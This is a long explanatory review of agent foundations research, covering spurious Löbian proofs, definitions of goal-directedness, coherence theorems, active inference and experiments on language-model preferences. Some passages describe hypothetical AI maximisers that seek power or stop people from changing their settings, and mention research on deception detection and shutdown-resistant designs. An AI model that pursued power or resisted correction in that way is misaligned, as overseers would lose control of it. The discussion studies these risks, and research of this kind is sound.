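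1. Suppose that *S* is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of *S* is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of *S* is true as well, because its condition is false.
5. Therefore, if *S* is provable, *S* is true.
6. The agent's own formal system can carry out all of this reasoning, so it can prove □*S* → *S*.
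7. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *S*, with no supposition left over. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The logic is valid, *S* is true, and more thought would not change the agent's decision. The agent refuses the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring it nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent refuses the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

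The agent in this example has a rule that treats the two bills differently, but a fairer agent can also be misled by a spurious proof. Suppose an agent looks for any proof about the payoffs, starting with the shortest, and takes whichever bill the proof shows is better. In this simple universe, it would take the $10. But if the universe is replaced by a longer program that behaves identically but is harder to predict, the agent finds the spurious proof first, because the non-spurious proof has to work through the extra complexity and the spurious one can bypass it.

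Adding uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still go wrong in the same way when it reasons about that case. Uncertainty about its own hardware doesn't guarantee sensible expectations. For example, an agent might believe it would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would then expect going right to be disastrous, because it would be insane at the time, so it would always go left.

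A more promising repair makes the agent occasionally take an action it could not predict, so that it learns from experience what each action brings. This works in many cases, but the agent learns what happens when it acts out of character. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee it and treats it as a freak event. With a general policy of stealing, the agent would not get the job, so its experiments would mislead it about the consequences of theft.

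People make this choice easily. A person who is sure she will take the $10 may feel that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still sees that the $5 is worth less. Demski and Garrabrant infer that human decision-making does something that current theory does not capture. They worry that the basic concept of choosing an action for its consequences fails even when nothing is uncertain and one option is plainly worth more. They don't expect future AI systems to be written in formal logic or to lose money in this way.

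The example is good evidence of a gap in the theory but much weaker evidence that the gap is dangerous, since neither people nor the evolution that produced them needed to fill it. Demski and Garrabrant present the research as an intellectual puzzle rather than arguing from that danger, although they think developers would be in a bad position if they built powerful optimisers while their own concepts were so confused.

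Related work has had some success. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Standard causal reasoning holds the other player's choice fixed, so it leads even two identical programs, which must choose alike, to betray each other. Soares and Fallenstein report that in 2014 Bárász and colleagues built programs that read each other's code and act on what they can prove about each other. Some of these programs cooperate reliably and cannot be exploited by others.

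### Five tests for goal-directedness

MIRI studies how an ideal agent could exist inside the world. Shimi, Campolo and Collman wanted to know which real systems have goals. They reviewed what AI researchers, philosophers and psychologists had written about goals, found five recurring themes and turned each into a test for proposed definitions.

| Theme | What writers had noticed | Test for a definition |
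|---|---|---|
| What goals are | Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to exactly what happened and 0 to everything else | Goals cannot include every utility function; they must be a narrower set or a different kind of thing |
| Explainability | Knowing that AlphaGo aims to win predicts the result of a game, though not the moves | As goal-directedness rises, explanations in terms of goals should predict better relative to mechanical ones |
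| Generalisation | Psychologists contrast flexible pursuit of a goal with automatic habit | Ability to adapt to changed surroundings should rise with goal-directedness |
| Far-sightedness | Writers on AI risk stress long-term plans; other fields mostly do not | The timescale of the goals should lengthen with goal-directedness |
| Competence | Bad chess players try to win too | A system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but its efficiency should rise with goal-directedness |

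The reviewers did not necessarily share all these intuitions, and some are open to challenge. For example, a quantilizer gives up some efficiency by design, but it may still be pursuing the same goal.

The tests can be applied to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires whenever this helps to predict it. The stance does well on explainability and generalisation but badly on goals, because it uses the everyday idea of a desire without defining what can count as one. It also doesn't specify what makes one explanation better than another, and people readily explain behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot that picked out keywords and turned statements into questions, quickly became attached to it. ELIZA would have counted as having goals under a definition that relied on what people find natural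 to say.

### Intuitions or uses?

Far-sightedness fits awkwardly with the other themes, because a system that looks only a few seconds ahead can have a goal in the ordinary sense. Writers on AI risk add this requirement because deception and the pursuit of power bring benefits only over time, so it comes more from the purpose of the concept than from its everyday meaning. Researchers disagreed about whether the project should start from that purpose.

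Shimi at first planned to define goal-directedness, test the definition against philosophical intuitions, and only then apply it to the risk arguments. He had tried working backwards from Stephen Omohundro's argument that AI systems would seek to improve themselves, looking for the property the argument relied on. He found only that a goal-directed system does things that help it reach its goal, which was the idea he was trying to define. He concluded that the risk arguments depended on the intuitions and could not replace them.

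His critics had two replies. The first was that testing definitions against intuitions might eliminate one that served the risk arguments well, so intuitions could suggest where to look but should not rule definitions out. The second was that agency, like tables or democracy, may have no fundamental property to find. On this view, researchers should treat agency as a loose cluster of traits, identify those that add much to the danger and little to a system's usefulness, and look for ways of training AI that prevent them. Shimi answered that nobody yet understood the traits well enough to design such training.

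Shimi changed his mind after John Wentworth pressed him to start from applications. He wrote that his earlier approach had led him into tangents whose relevance he couldn't check, and had hidden promising lines of research. He then listed four uses and asked what each required of the concept of agency.

The first was to explain convergent subgoals, the intermediate aims that instrumental convergence predicts. Shimi wanted high goal-directedness to be necessary but not sufficient for these subgoals, so that a system with low goal-directedness would not have them. To find the right property, he proposed comparing systems that have each subgoal with systems that lack it, and looking for conditions that theorems about power-seeking require.

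Another aim was to find a replacement for optimal policies. Theorists often represent an AI's goal by the policy that pursues it perfectly, but nobody builds such policies for complicated tasks. Even AlphaGo does not play perfect Go. If a danger arises only with optimal policies, studying it may waste time, but if it also arises with merely competent systems, researchers who are watching for optimality will notice it too late. The replacement concept therefore has to cover competent, imperfect systems without covering every system.

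The next use was in inner alignment, the problem of making a trained model's own aims match the aims of its training. The original argument concerned models that search internally for good options, but Shimi expected some dangerous models to pursue goals without such a search. He wanted a concept of goal-directedness broad enough to include them, but narrow enough that the argument would apply to every system it covered.

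The last use was to explain why approval-directed systems might be safer. These systems choose the action a supervisor would approve of, rather than the one that best achieves an outcome. Shimi believed they were less goal-directed than pure maximisers, but he had not found a convincing explanation.

These requirements constrain the concept more than the five tests do. Among trained models, the concept must include everything with convergent subgoals and exclude everything to which the argument about inner alignment does not apply. If that argument does not apply to some models with convergent subgoals, no single concept can meet both requirements. Researchers also risk assuming what they should discover. If they reject any definition that rates approval-directed systems as highly goal-directed, they cannot cite the definition they keep as evidence that such systems are safe. Similarly, choosing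 a definition that makes instrumental convergence true does not make companies more likely to build systems that satisfy the definition.

### The temptation to formalise too early

*Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, also by Shimi, describes how an argument that seemed clear can fail when a colleague finds a weak step, or when people disagree about a term and the claim turns out to be trivially right or trivially wrong. Mathematics offers an escape from this, especially for people trained in it. Shimi warns that they may come to prefer an inaccurate formal version to the informal idea it was meant to capture, and eventually forget the idea. They may also judge the work by the standards of mathematics, where a correct proof counts as success even if its definitions don't capture the idea. For example, the utility function that rewards exactly what happened is precise but gives no information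 about what a system is trying to do.

Shimi meant this as advice for people with his own habits, not as a case against formal work. A commenter replied that a fully clarified concept will almost by definition have a natural formalisation. If so, the dispute is about when to formalise. Cantor's definition of size supports both sides, since it had to be precise and match what people wanted the word to mean.

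### Turning the risk arguments into theorems

Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow, leads the group Dovetail. Its *Our research agenda* points out that people who fear an AI catastrophe rely on conceptual arguments, which give little precise guidance on how to proceed safely and which many machine learning engineers do not accept. The group is betting that it can state many aspects of these arguments as theorems. It distinguishes this from trying to prove that a particular piece of software is safe. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair says he wants to use proofs to understand how systems behave, not to certify them.

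Dovetail also hopes to find safe designs among the many possible AI systems. It expects safety to depend largely on general features of a design: how strongly it optimises, whether its optimisation stays within a limited domain, and how closely it resembles an ideal agent. It assumes that mathematics can reveal these features more efficiently than experiments on existing models, and that the results will apply to the systems companies build. The last assumption seems the most open to doubt. As with Turner's theorems about power-seeking, a theorem about catastrophe would persuade sceptical engineers only if they agreed that it described their systems accurately.

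Altair tests definitions of optimisation against awkward examples, including a ball rolling downhill, a gas settling into equilibrium, biological evolution and a bottle cap. The ball reaches the bottom from many starting points, so it counts as an optimiser under any definition that only requires a system to end up in a few states. The cap stops water from spilling out of a bottle, but hardly anyone would say that it is trying to. Altair also wants to prove that a process that succeeds in many different worlds must be something like an agent, with a model of its world.

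Progress is hard to judge because, as Dovetail acknowledges, its problems have no well-defined criteria for success. Part of the task is to find definitions that people will accept. Altair wrote that he expected even incremental results to take years. He hoped for something publishable after about three years and a substantial body of results after six, even if they were negative. He did not plan experiments, because he would have been doing them only to look scientific. When one reader asked how he would know that he was making real progress, another pointed out that Einstein was puzzling over light at 16 and had no finished idea for about ten years. That example shows that a great result can follow years without a finished idea, but not how often this happens. Einstein's theory also eventually made predictions that other people could check.

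In 2025 Dovetail won a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder. It advertised ten-week posts for mathematicians, with a possible extension to a year, on a team of roughly four to six people led by Altair and Alfred Harwood (Dovetail, 2025, *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship*). One fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, has been working since November 2025 to extend proofs about which agents must contain world models and to define world models more generally. Dovetail acknowledges on its deconfusion page that the larger effort to define agents and prove their properties "hasn't succeeded yet".

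One of Altair's questions is how to examine a machine learning system to determine whether it is, or contains, an agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* rejects objective measurement of this kind and instead proposes developing models in which goal-directedness emerges from the interaction of many agents over time.

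## Does consistent choice amount to having a goal?

To find out whether a machine has goals, we could begin by checking whether its choices are consistent. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about consistent choice, which states that an agent whose preferences obey four rules acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Some researchers have used results of this kind to predict what advanced AI will be like. Others reply that we can learn almost nothing about that from the theorem.

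### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water. Getting tea for certain also counts as a lottery. The four rules, or axioms, are these:

| Axiom | What it requires | Somebody who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | Cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine, but does not think them equally good either |
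| Transitivity | If L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N | Prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea |
| Continuity | If L is better than M, and M better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M | Prefers a good lunch to a plain one, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get it |
| Independence | Mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better | Prefers tea to coffee, but would rather flip a coin for coffee or water than for tea or water |

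If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function *u* that gives each outcome ω a number, such that the agent ranks L at least as high as M exactly when

Σ L(ω) *u*(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) *u*(ω),

where L(ω) is the probability of ω under lottery L. As Levine notes, the function is unique except that one can multiply it by a positive number or add a constant, much as one can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

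The utilities come from the agent's own choices. Suppose a woman likes tea best, coffee next and water least. We can assign tea a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some chance of tea, with water otherwise, that she finds as good as getting coffee for certain. If that chance is 70%, coffee has a utility of 0.7. Suppose she is then offered a coin flip between coffee and water. By independence, she can replace the coffee with the mixture she finds equally good, which gives her a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of tea. The utility of the coin flip is therefore 0.35, which is also its expected utility.

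She need not do any of this arithmetic. The theorem shows only that somebody else could describe her preferences in this way.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent that violates them paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example of how someone might come to have circular preferences. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in each case she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

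Suppose she has a cup with one lump and $10, and that she would pay at least $1 for any swap she prefers.

1. A waiter offers her three lumps instead of one for $1. She accepts and has $9.
2. He offers her two lumps instead of three for $1. She accepts and has $8.
3. He offers her one lump instead of two for $1. She accepts and has $7.

She has the cup she started with and $3 less, and the waiter can begin again.

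This version works only if she does not look ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that accepting two lumps will lead her to pay for one, which she likes less than three. So she buys the three lumps and refuses the next offer, having spent $1 on something she wanted. Gustafsson acknowledges this but argues that other money pumps work even against agents with foresight. He finds the arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling, but for continuity he has only something close to a money pump.

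### From consistent preferences to advanced AI

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, applies this reasoning to AI. The coherence argument has four steps:

1. An agent with inconsistent preferences will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, which means that some other available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.
2. A very capable agent will not follow strategies that are dominated in ways humans can spot, because it could spot them too.
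3. To humans, its preferences will therefore look consistent.
4. An agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility, so humans should expect advanced AI to look like an expected utility maximiser.

Many people then add that expected utility maximisers are dangerous, because most of them would seek power.

Yudkowsky admits that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But he argues that if a powerful AI goes in circles because avoiding them is too hard, humans won't notice the circles either. Levine argues that competition may eliminate agents that waste resources on circular trades, whatever insight those agents have. The survivors would then look like maximisers whether or not anyone designed them that way.

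The argument assumes that the agent already wants something, as one of Yudkowsky's examples shows. Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million to save one life and turns down a chance to save another for $100,000, he could save more people by moving money from the first to the second. To avoid this, he must act as if he put one consistent price on a life, perhaps $500,000, even if he would be horrified to name it. The exception is options too big for his remaining budget. But Yudkowsky stipulates that Robert wants to save lives, and says himself that logic alone cannot prove it. We can learn from Robert's consistency how he will trade off the things he wants, but we can't learn what he wants or whether he wants anything.

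### Every thermostat is a perfect maximiser

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) accepts that a superintelligent system would look like an expected utility maximiser, but objects that everything else does too.

For any policy π, let *u* be 1 for every history in which the system always acts as π prescribes, and 0 for every other history. A system that follows π is certain to score 1, the highest possible score. If nothing happens by chance, only one history can occur under π, so *u* is 1 for what actually happens and 0 for everything else.

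A thermostat set to 20°C reads 18, 19 and then 21 degrees. It has the heating on for the first two readings and off for the third. This behaviour maximises a utility function that gives 1 to this history and 0 to all others. A broken thermostat that never switches the heating on maximises a different function equally well. Nobody can money-pump either thermostat, but these functions are useless for prediction, because you have to know what a thermostat will do before you can write its function down.

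A utility function could instead deduct a point for each degree by which the room differs from 20°C, every minute for the next century. A highly capable maximiser of this function would have reasons to seal the windows, secure its power supply and stop people from changing the setting. The working thermostat, which maximises a utility function built from its own actions, has no such reasons. Both are maximisers, so the danger must come from the kind of utility function.

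The same problem affects the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Shah imagines a function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. The only harm from this error is a sore toe. Small errors are dangerous when they concern something broad, such as whether people's experiences should reflect reality, and when a capable system is pursuing the outcomes the function favors.

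To answer the objection that thermostats are too simple to be relevant, Shah describes a robot that understands how the world works and how to change it, but only twitches, because its knowledge has no effect on its actions. He agrees that nobody would build this robot, but that is because of what people choose to build, and he is disputing only the claim that intelligence alone implies goals. He leaves open whether people are likely to build AI with goals.

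### When are two outcomes the same?

The money pump seems to show that some behaviour is inconsistent. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) examines what it takes to conclude this. He imagines a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco.

Suppose the traveller cares only about where she is, and could have stayed put each time. Let *v* be what being in each city is worth to her in dollars. Her three choices imply

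*v*(San Jose) ≥ *v*(San Francisco) + 50,
*v*(Berkeley) ≥ *v*(San Jose) + 50,
*v*(San Francisco) ≥ *v*(Berkeley) + 50.

Adding these up gives 0 ≥ 150, so no such *v* exists and her choices are inconsistent. But if she cares about whole journeys, she may enjoy a round trip. An agent with preferences over entire histories can never reveal an inconsistency, because it lives through only one history.

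None of the coherence theorems require an agent to care only about the state of the world at a single moment. Someone could add this requirement to defend the coherence argument, but it would rule out sensible goals. For example, a person might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world in the last year may contain no record of whether anyone read it in earlier years. People who keep promises or obey moral rules also care about how outcomes come about.

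Even this restriction would not be enough, because the traveller never returns to exactly the same state. She is older and remembers the trip. People ignore such details when they judge one another's consistency. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, your friends will think you inconsistent, even though you now remember refusing the first one. No theorem requires an AI to ignore the same details.

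Ngo concludes that coherence constrains real behaviour only after somebody sorts outcomes by the features that humans consider important. Much of the constraint that seemed to come from the mathematics therefore comes from the human choice of features. He would rather talk about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. He later lost confidence that his distinction between states and histories was right, but stood by the broad argument.

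### Better predictions and simpler goals

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's construction but thinks it misses a connection. Fernandez's test is whether describing something as a maximiser is the best way to predict it, which is close to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance.

Fernandez compares two computer programs that predict the twitching robot. One just prints "twitch" repeatedly. The other models the whole world and then looks for the action that best brings about whatever the robot's twitches cause. The second program is much longer but predicts nothing more. With a chess engine, by contrast, you would usually do better to predict its next move by asking what you would play if you wanted to win than by working through its code by hand.

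Unlike the theorem, this test separates the chess engine from the robot. It also gives some support to the power-seeking argument. If the best way to predict a system is to imagine having its goal, and you would gather resources to achieve that goal, then you should expect the system to gather resources too.

But the best way to predict something depends on who is predicting. In a comment on Fernandez's post, Shah points out that some of his relatives understand their laptops best as things with goals, which gives them no reason to worry that the laptops will take over the world. Fernandez also offers a standard that depends less on the observer, the length of the shortest program that predicts the behaviour. This length varies with the programming language, but by at most a fixed amount, because you can add a translator from one language to the other. The difference hardly matters for a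 long, complicated record of behaviour, but it could change the verdict on a short one. Another commenter objects that the test is of little use for judging an AI design in advance, because finding out whether the maximiser model predicts the system well requires working out what the system will do, and by then you could check directly whether it deceives anyone.

Shah suggests looking at simpler utility functions. If an agent contains an explicit utility function and maximises it, he expects the agent to be goal-directed most of the time, because the function has to be fairly simple to fit inside the agent. This excludes functions that only list what happened. For a thermostat that makes a decision every minute, such a list would need 1,440 entries a day.

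Simplicity does not solve the problem by itself. "Score 1 if the current action is a twitch" is a very simple utility function, and the twitching robot maximises it. The robot would have a reason to protect itself only if the function rewarded the total number of twitches over time. So for an agent to be goal-directed, its utility function must also depend on what happens later in the world, and no coherence theorem requires that. Training might produce such a function. If developers grade an AI on whether its program works an hour later, a strategy that goes in circles will get a low grade, even if the AI "prefers" histories with circles in them. This is a good reason to expect some goal-directed AI, but it rests on facts about training rather than on the axioms.

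Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accordingly treats coherence as a pressure towards having goals, not as proof that an agent has one. An agent that notices it is wasting effort may change itself, designers may correct it, and competitors may drive out agents that remain inconsistent. This version survives Shah's objection, but the pressure depends on what the agent wants. An agent that wants several things inconsistently loses some of what it wants, so it has a reason to change. The twitching robot loses nothing by its own standards, so only its designers or competitors could push it towards a goal.

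### Agents that cannot compare some options

Shah and Ngo ask whether maximising expected utility means anything. A separate objection is that an agent can avoid exploitation without doing it. In *There are no coherence theorems*, EJT (2023) argues that writers on AI safety often cite theorems that do not exist. These theorems are usually said to show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives a utility function from the axioms but does not cover what happens to agents that break them, so the money pumps are needed to show that those agents can be exploited.

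Completeness may be the weakest point. Suppose a man cannot rank a week in Rome against a violin. If he were indifferent, adding $1 to the week in Rome would make him prefer it to the violin, but it doesn't. No utility function over these options fits him. It would need *u*(Rome) = *u*(violin) because he prefers neither, and *u*(Rome + $1) = *u*(violin) because he still prefers neither after the $1 is added. But he prefers more money to less, so *u*(Rome + $1) must be greater than *u*(Rome).

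He may trade the week in Rome for the violin, and then trade the violin for the week in Rome minus $1, which would leave him worse off than when he started. He can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one he has already turned down. Since he gave up Rome for the violin, he refuses Rome minus $1 and keeps the violin. He still can't rank the violin against the week in Rome, but nobody can exploit him this way.

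The rule's drawbacks are that the man has to remember what he gave up, and that two people with the same possessions and preferences may choose differently because of their pasts. Gustafsson defends completeness with a money pump of his own, and he argues against trying to escape money pumps by sticking to a plan. By his account, his arguments for transitivity and independence rely on completeness, and his argument for continuity relies on all three other axioms. If completeness is optional, an advanced AI could have gaps in its preferences without being foolish, and some researchers hope to use such gaps to design AI that does not resist shutdown.

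Shah's construction still applies to the man in the example, since some utility function over whole histories fits whatever he does. He fails to maximise utility only if we define outcomes as things like Rome and the violin, and Ngo showed that the money pump requires the same definition.

### A goal as a prediction

A goal can be written as a probability distribution instead of a utility function. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes an agent as something that tries to avoid surprise. The agent's goal is a distribution *g* over observations, which gives high probability to the observations it would like to receive. Levine's example is a creature whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C. Cold is surprising under this distribution, so the creature puts on a coat.

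The surprise of an observation *x* is −log *g*(*x*). The agent prefers policies with a low value of

*F*(π) = Σ E[−log *g*(*x*ₜ)] − Σ *I*(*z*ₜ; *x*ₜ).

The first sum is the total surprise the agent expects under policy π, measured against its goal. In the second sum, *I*(*z*ₜ; *x*ₜ) is the information the agent expects the observation at time *t*, *x*ₜ, to give about the hidden state of the world, *z*ₜ.

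Suppose the creature's goal assigns probability 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. In natural logarithms, the surprise is 0.11 for warmth and 2.30 for cold. If a coat keeps it warm 95% of the time, its expected surprise is 0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 2.30 ≈ 0.22. Without the coat it is warm half the time, and its expected surprise is about 1.20.

If we leave out information for the moment and set *u* = log *g* (or, for a whole course of events, the sum of log *g*(*x*ₜ) over time), then minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility. Conversely, we can turn any bounded utility function on a finite set of observations into a distribution *g* by taking e to the power of each utility and dividing by the total. This translation covers only a limited class of utility functions, though, because they must add up over time and depend only on what the agent observes.

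The information term is the main thing active inference adds to ordinary expected utility maximisation. An ordinary maximiser values information only if it could lead to better decisions later, and working this out may require a lot of planning. An active-inference agent values information directly, one step ahead. Suppose that looking at the sky will tell the creature which of two equally likely kinds of weather is coming. That information is worth log 2, or about 0.69. If looking adds 0.3 to its expected surprise, the creature still looks, even if it has no plan that depends on the weather. Levine describes this as a substitute for planning that takes less computation. Valuing information directly also helps to answer an old objection, that an agent that avoids surprise should stay in a dark, quiet room for ever. The agent would learn nothing there, and its goal may be to observe something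 else.

Active inference is useful for modelling agents with limited computing power, but it is still open to Shah's objection. If *g* gives every observation the same probability, all policies have the same expected surprise and differ only in the information term. If the observer is also free to assume that the system's world model treats observations as uninformative, that term can be removed too, and any behaviour, including twitching, is optimal.

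### Do language models' choices fit a utility function?

A test of consistency means something if the experimenter fixes the outcomes before looking at the choices. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes and asked each model which of two it would prefer, presenting pairs in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first. They then fitted a model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), so that

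P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the predicted probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as the gap between them grows.

Shah's trick does not work here, because the fitted model could easily have failed. It has only two numbers for each outcome, and 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit was better for more capable AI models. These models also had firmer preferences, and the utility of a lottery came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of preferences formed cycles. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States.

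These results are evidence that the models' answers had a consistent structure, which the theorem alone could not establish about any system, but they are weaker evidence that the models have goals. A restaurant guide can rank 500 restaurants consistently without having a goal, and a model that has learned from human writing which outcomes people prefer might rank outcomes in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities predicted answers to open-ended questions, and found that the largest models chose the outcome with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time. This test still measured what a model writes when asked to choose, not what it does over a long task.

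Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell later questioned this format in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that the preferences language models express can change a great deal depending on how a question is asked, and that the apparent ranking of lives by country depended on forcing the model to choose. Forced choices also hide gaps in preferences. A model that cannot compare two outcomes and a model that finds them equally good may both split their answers evenly, which would produce the same fitted utilities. Adding a small bonus to one outcome would help distinguish the two cases, as the extra dollar did with Rome and the violin.

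## Is agency one property, and does it belong to the system itself?

Consistent choices do not show that a system has goals, so something else must distinguish a system that wants things from one that only ranks them. Realists about agency look for this difference inside the system, in states that work as beliefs and desires. Instrumentalists hold that a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behavior well, whatever is inside. A developer could in principle find out whether an AI is an agent before switching it on if the realists are right, but may have to watch it act if the instrumentalists are.

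### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The best-known realist account comes from the philosophy of action. In 1963, Donald Davidson argued that an event is an action if the right belief and desire cause it. A woman who wants to stay dry and believes it will rain has a reason to take an umbrella. If that belief and desire cause her to take one, she has acted. In 1987, Michael Bratman argued that intentions are a separate kind of state from beliefs and desires. Someone can want both to go running and to stay at home without making a mistake, but if she intends to go running and then simply doesn't, something has gone wrong. Intentions also persist until there is a reason to reconsider them, and they lead to further intentions, such as the intention to find her shoes.

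The extra state, intention, matters for AI because a language model might have counterparts of beliefs and desires but not of intentions. It could have an accurate picture of the world and rank outcomes consistently, as the largest models in Mazeika's experiment did, without settling on a plan and sticking to it.

Even all three states together are not enough. Suppose a man at a party intends to drop a glass to distract the other guests, and the thought makes him so nervous that the glass slips from his hand. His intention caused the glass to fall, but he did not drop it on purpose. Philosophers have not agreed on how an intention must cause a movement for the movement to be intentional. Researchers who find a representation of a goal inside a model must therefore also show that it guides the model's behaviour as a goal would.

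### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined a chess player trying to predict the moves of a computer opponent. From the physical stance, the player would trace electrical currents through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, he would follow the program's instructions and assume that every part works as intended. From the intentional stance, he would work out the best move given the computer's information and its goal of winning, and expect the computer to make it.

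Each stance has its own weakness. Someone who relies on the design stance will not foresee a blown fuse, and someone who relies on the intentional stance will not foresee a program flaw that makes the computer give away its queen. People can switch freely between the stances. An opponent takes the intentional stance, a programmer improving the machine takes the design stance, and a repairman takes the physical stance. Dennett calls the choice "pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong". He thought that worrying about whether the computer really has beliefs was misplaced, because its opponent makes the same prediction whether he talks about its beliefs or its stored information.

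The intentional stance is most useful when a system is well designed for some goal and the other stances are impractical. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that it is the best available tool for explaining language models. Programmers usually understand software by what they wrote it to do, but nobody wrote the billions of numbers inside a language model.

But the stance needs a starting point, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires. If a mouse runs away from a hole where a cat is waiting, we assume that it wants to live and infer that it has seen the cat. A mouse that wanted to die might run the same way if it had mistaken cheese in that direction for a cat. Dennett took natural selection as his starting point. He argued that even on a distant planet, we could assume that creatures have goals suited to survival and reproduction.

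Language models have no such anchor. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers are often unsure about a model's goals and its beliefs at the same time. A model that only produces text has no actions apart from its statements, so when it contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement to treat as its belief. The training objective might substitute for natural selection, but a model can learn aims that differ from that objective.

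### Detecting an agent before it acts

If agency consists of internal states, researchers could look for those states before a model's release, or try to design models without them. A strict instrumentalist would say that this cannot work, because an internal state counts as a goal only because of the behaviour it helps produce. This view is hard to reconcile with engineering practice. Before running a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to earn rewards, the people who build it already expect it to pursue rewards.

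Animals, companies and neural networks produce goal-directed behaviour by very different means, so a model may be an agent even if researchers find no familiar mechanism in it. A short record of behaviour is not conclusive either. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) note in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that the best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and that systems with the same outward behaviour can work quite differently inside.

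List takes a middle position. If treating a system as an agent predicts its behaviour well, he counts that as evidence that the system is an agent, but not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it is not the ability itself. Physicists also infer that gravity exists from how well it explains the motion of bodies. On this view, a developer can use both kinds of evidence, and treating a system as an agent could predict its behaviour well even if it isn't one.

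List also argues that the agent would be the whole system that makes the choices, not the computer that runs it, just as a person, rather than her brain, makes choices. For a language model working on software, that system includes its instructions, notes and tools as well as the trained network.

The choice between the two views may matter less than it seems for language agents, which reason about and store their goals and plans in ordinary English. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that these agents have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories. The main exception is a theory that might require internal workings like those of humans. Plans in English are also unusually easy to inspect, but a plan that a system has written down may not be what drives its behaviour, so the problem of the nervous party guest remains.

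### Comparing two descriptions by Bayes's rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that takes inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal together with a procedure for working out which actions serve it. An observer starts with a list of possible devices and a list of possible agents, and calculates how probable each list makes the observed behaviour. If the observer considers agents and devices equally likely at the start, Bayes's rule gives

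P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*),

where *G* is the weighted average probability that the agents on the list would behave in this way, and *D* is the same average for the devices.

Suppose a triangle on a grid moves towards a target five times in a row. An agent with that target would make each move with probability 0.9, while an object moving at random in one of four directions would make it with probability 0.25. The five moves multiply the odds of agency by

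(0.9 / 0.25)⁵ = 3.6⁵ ≈ 605.

An observer who starts at even odds should end at about 605 to 1. If the observer starts at 1 to 100 because agents are rare in such places, they should end at about 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

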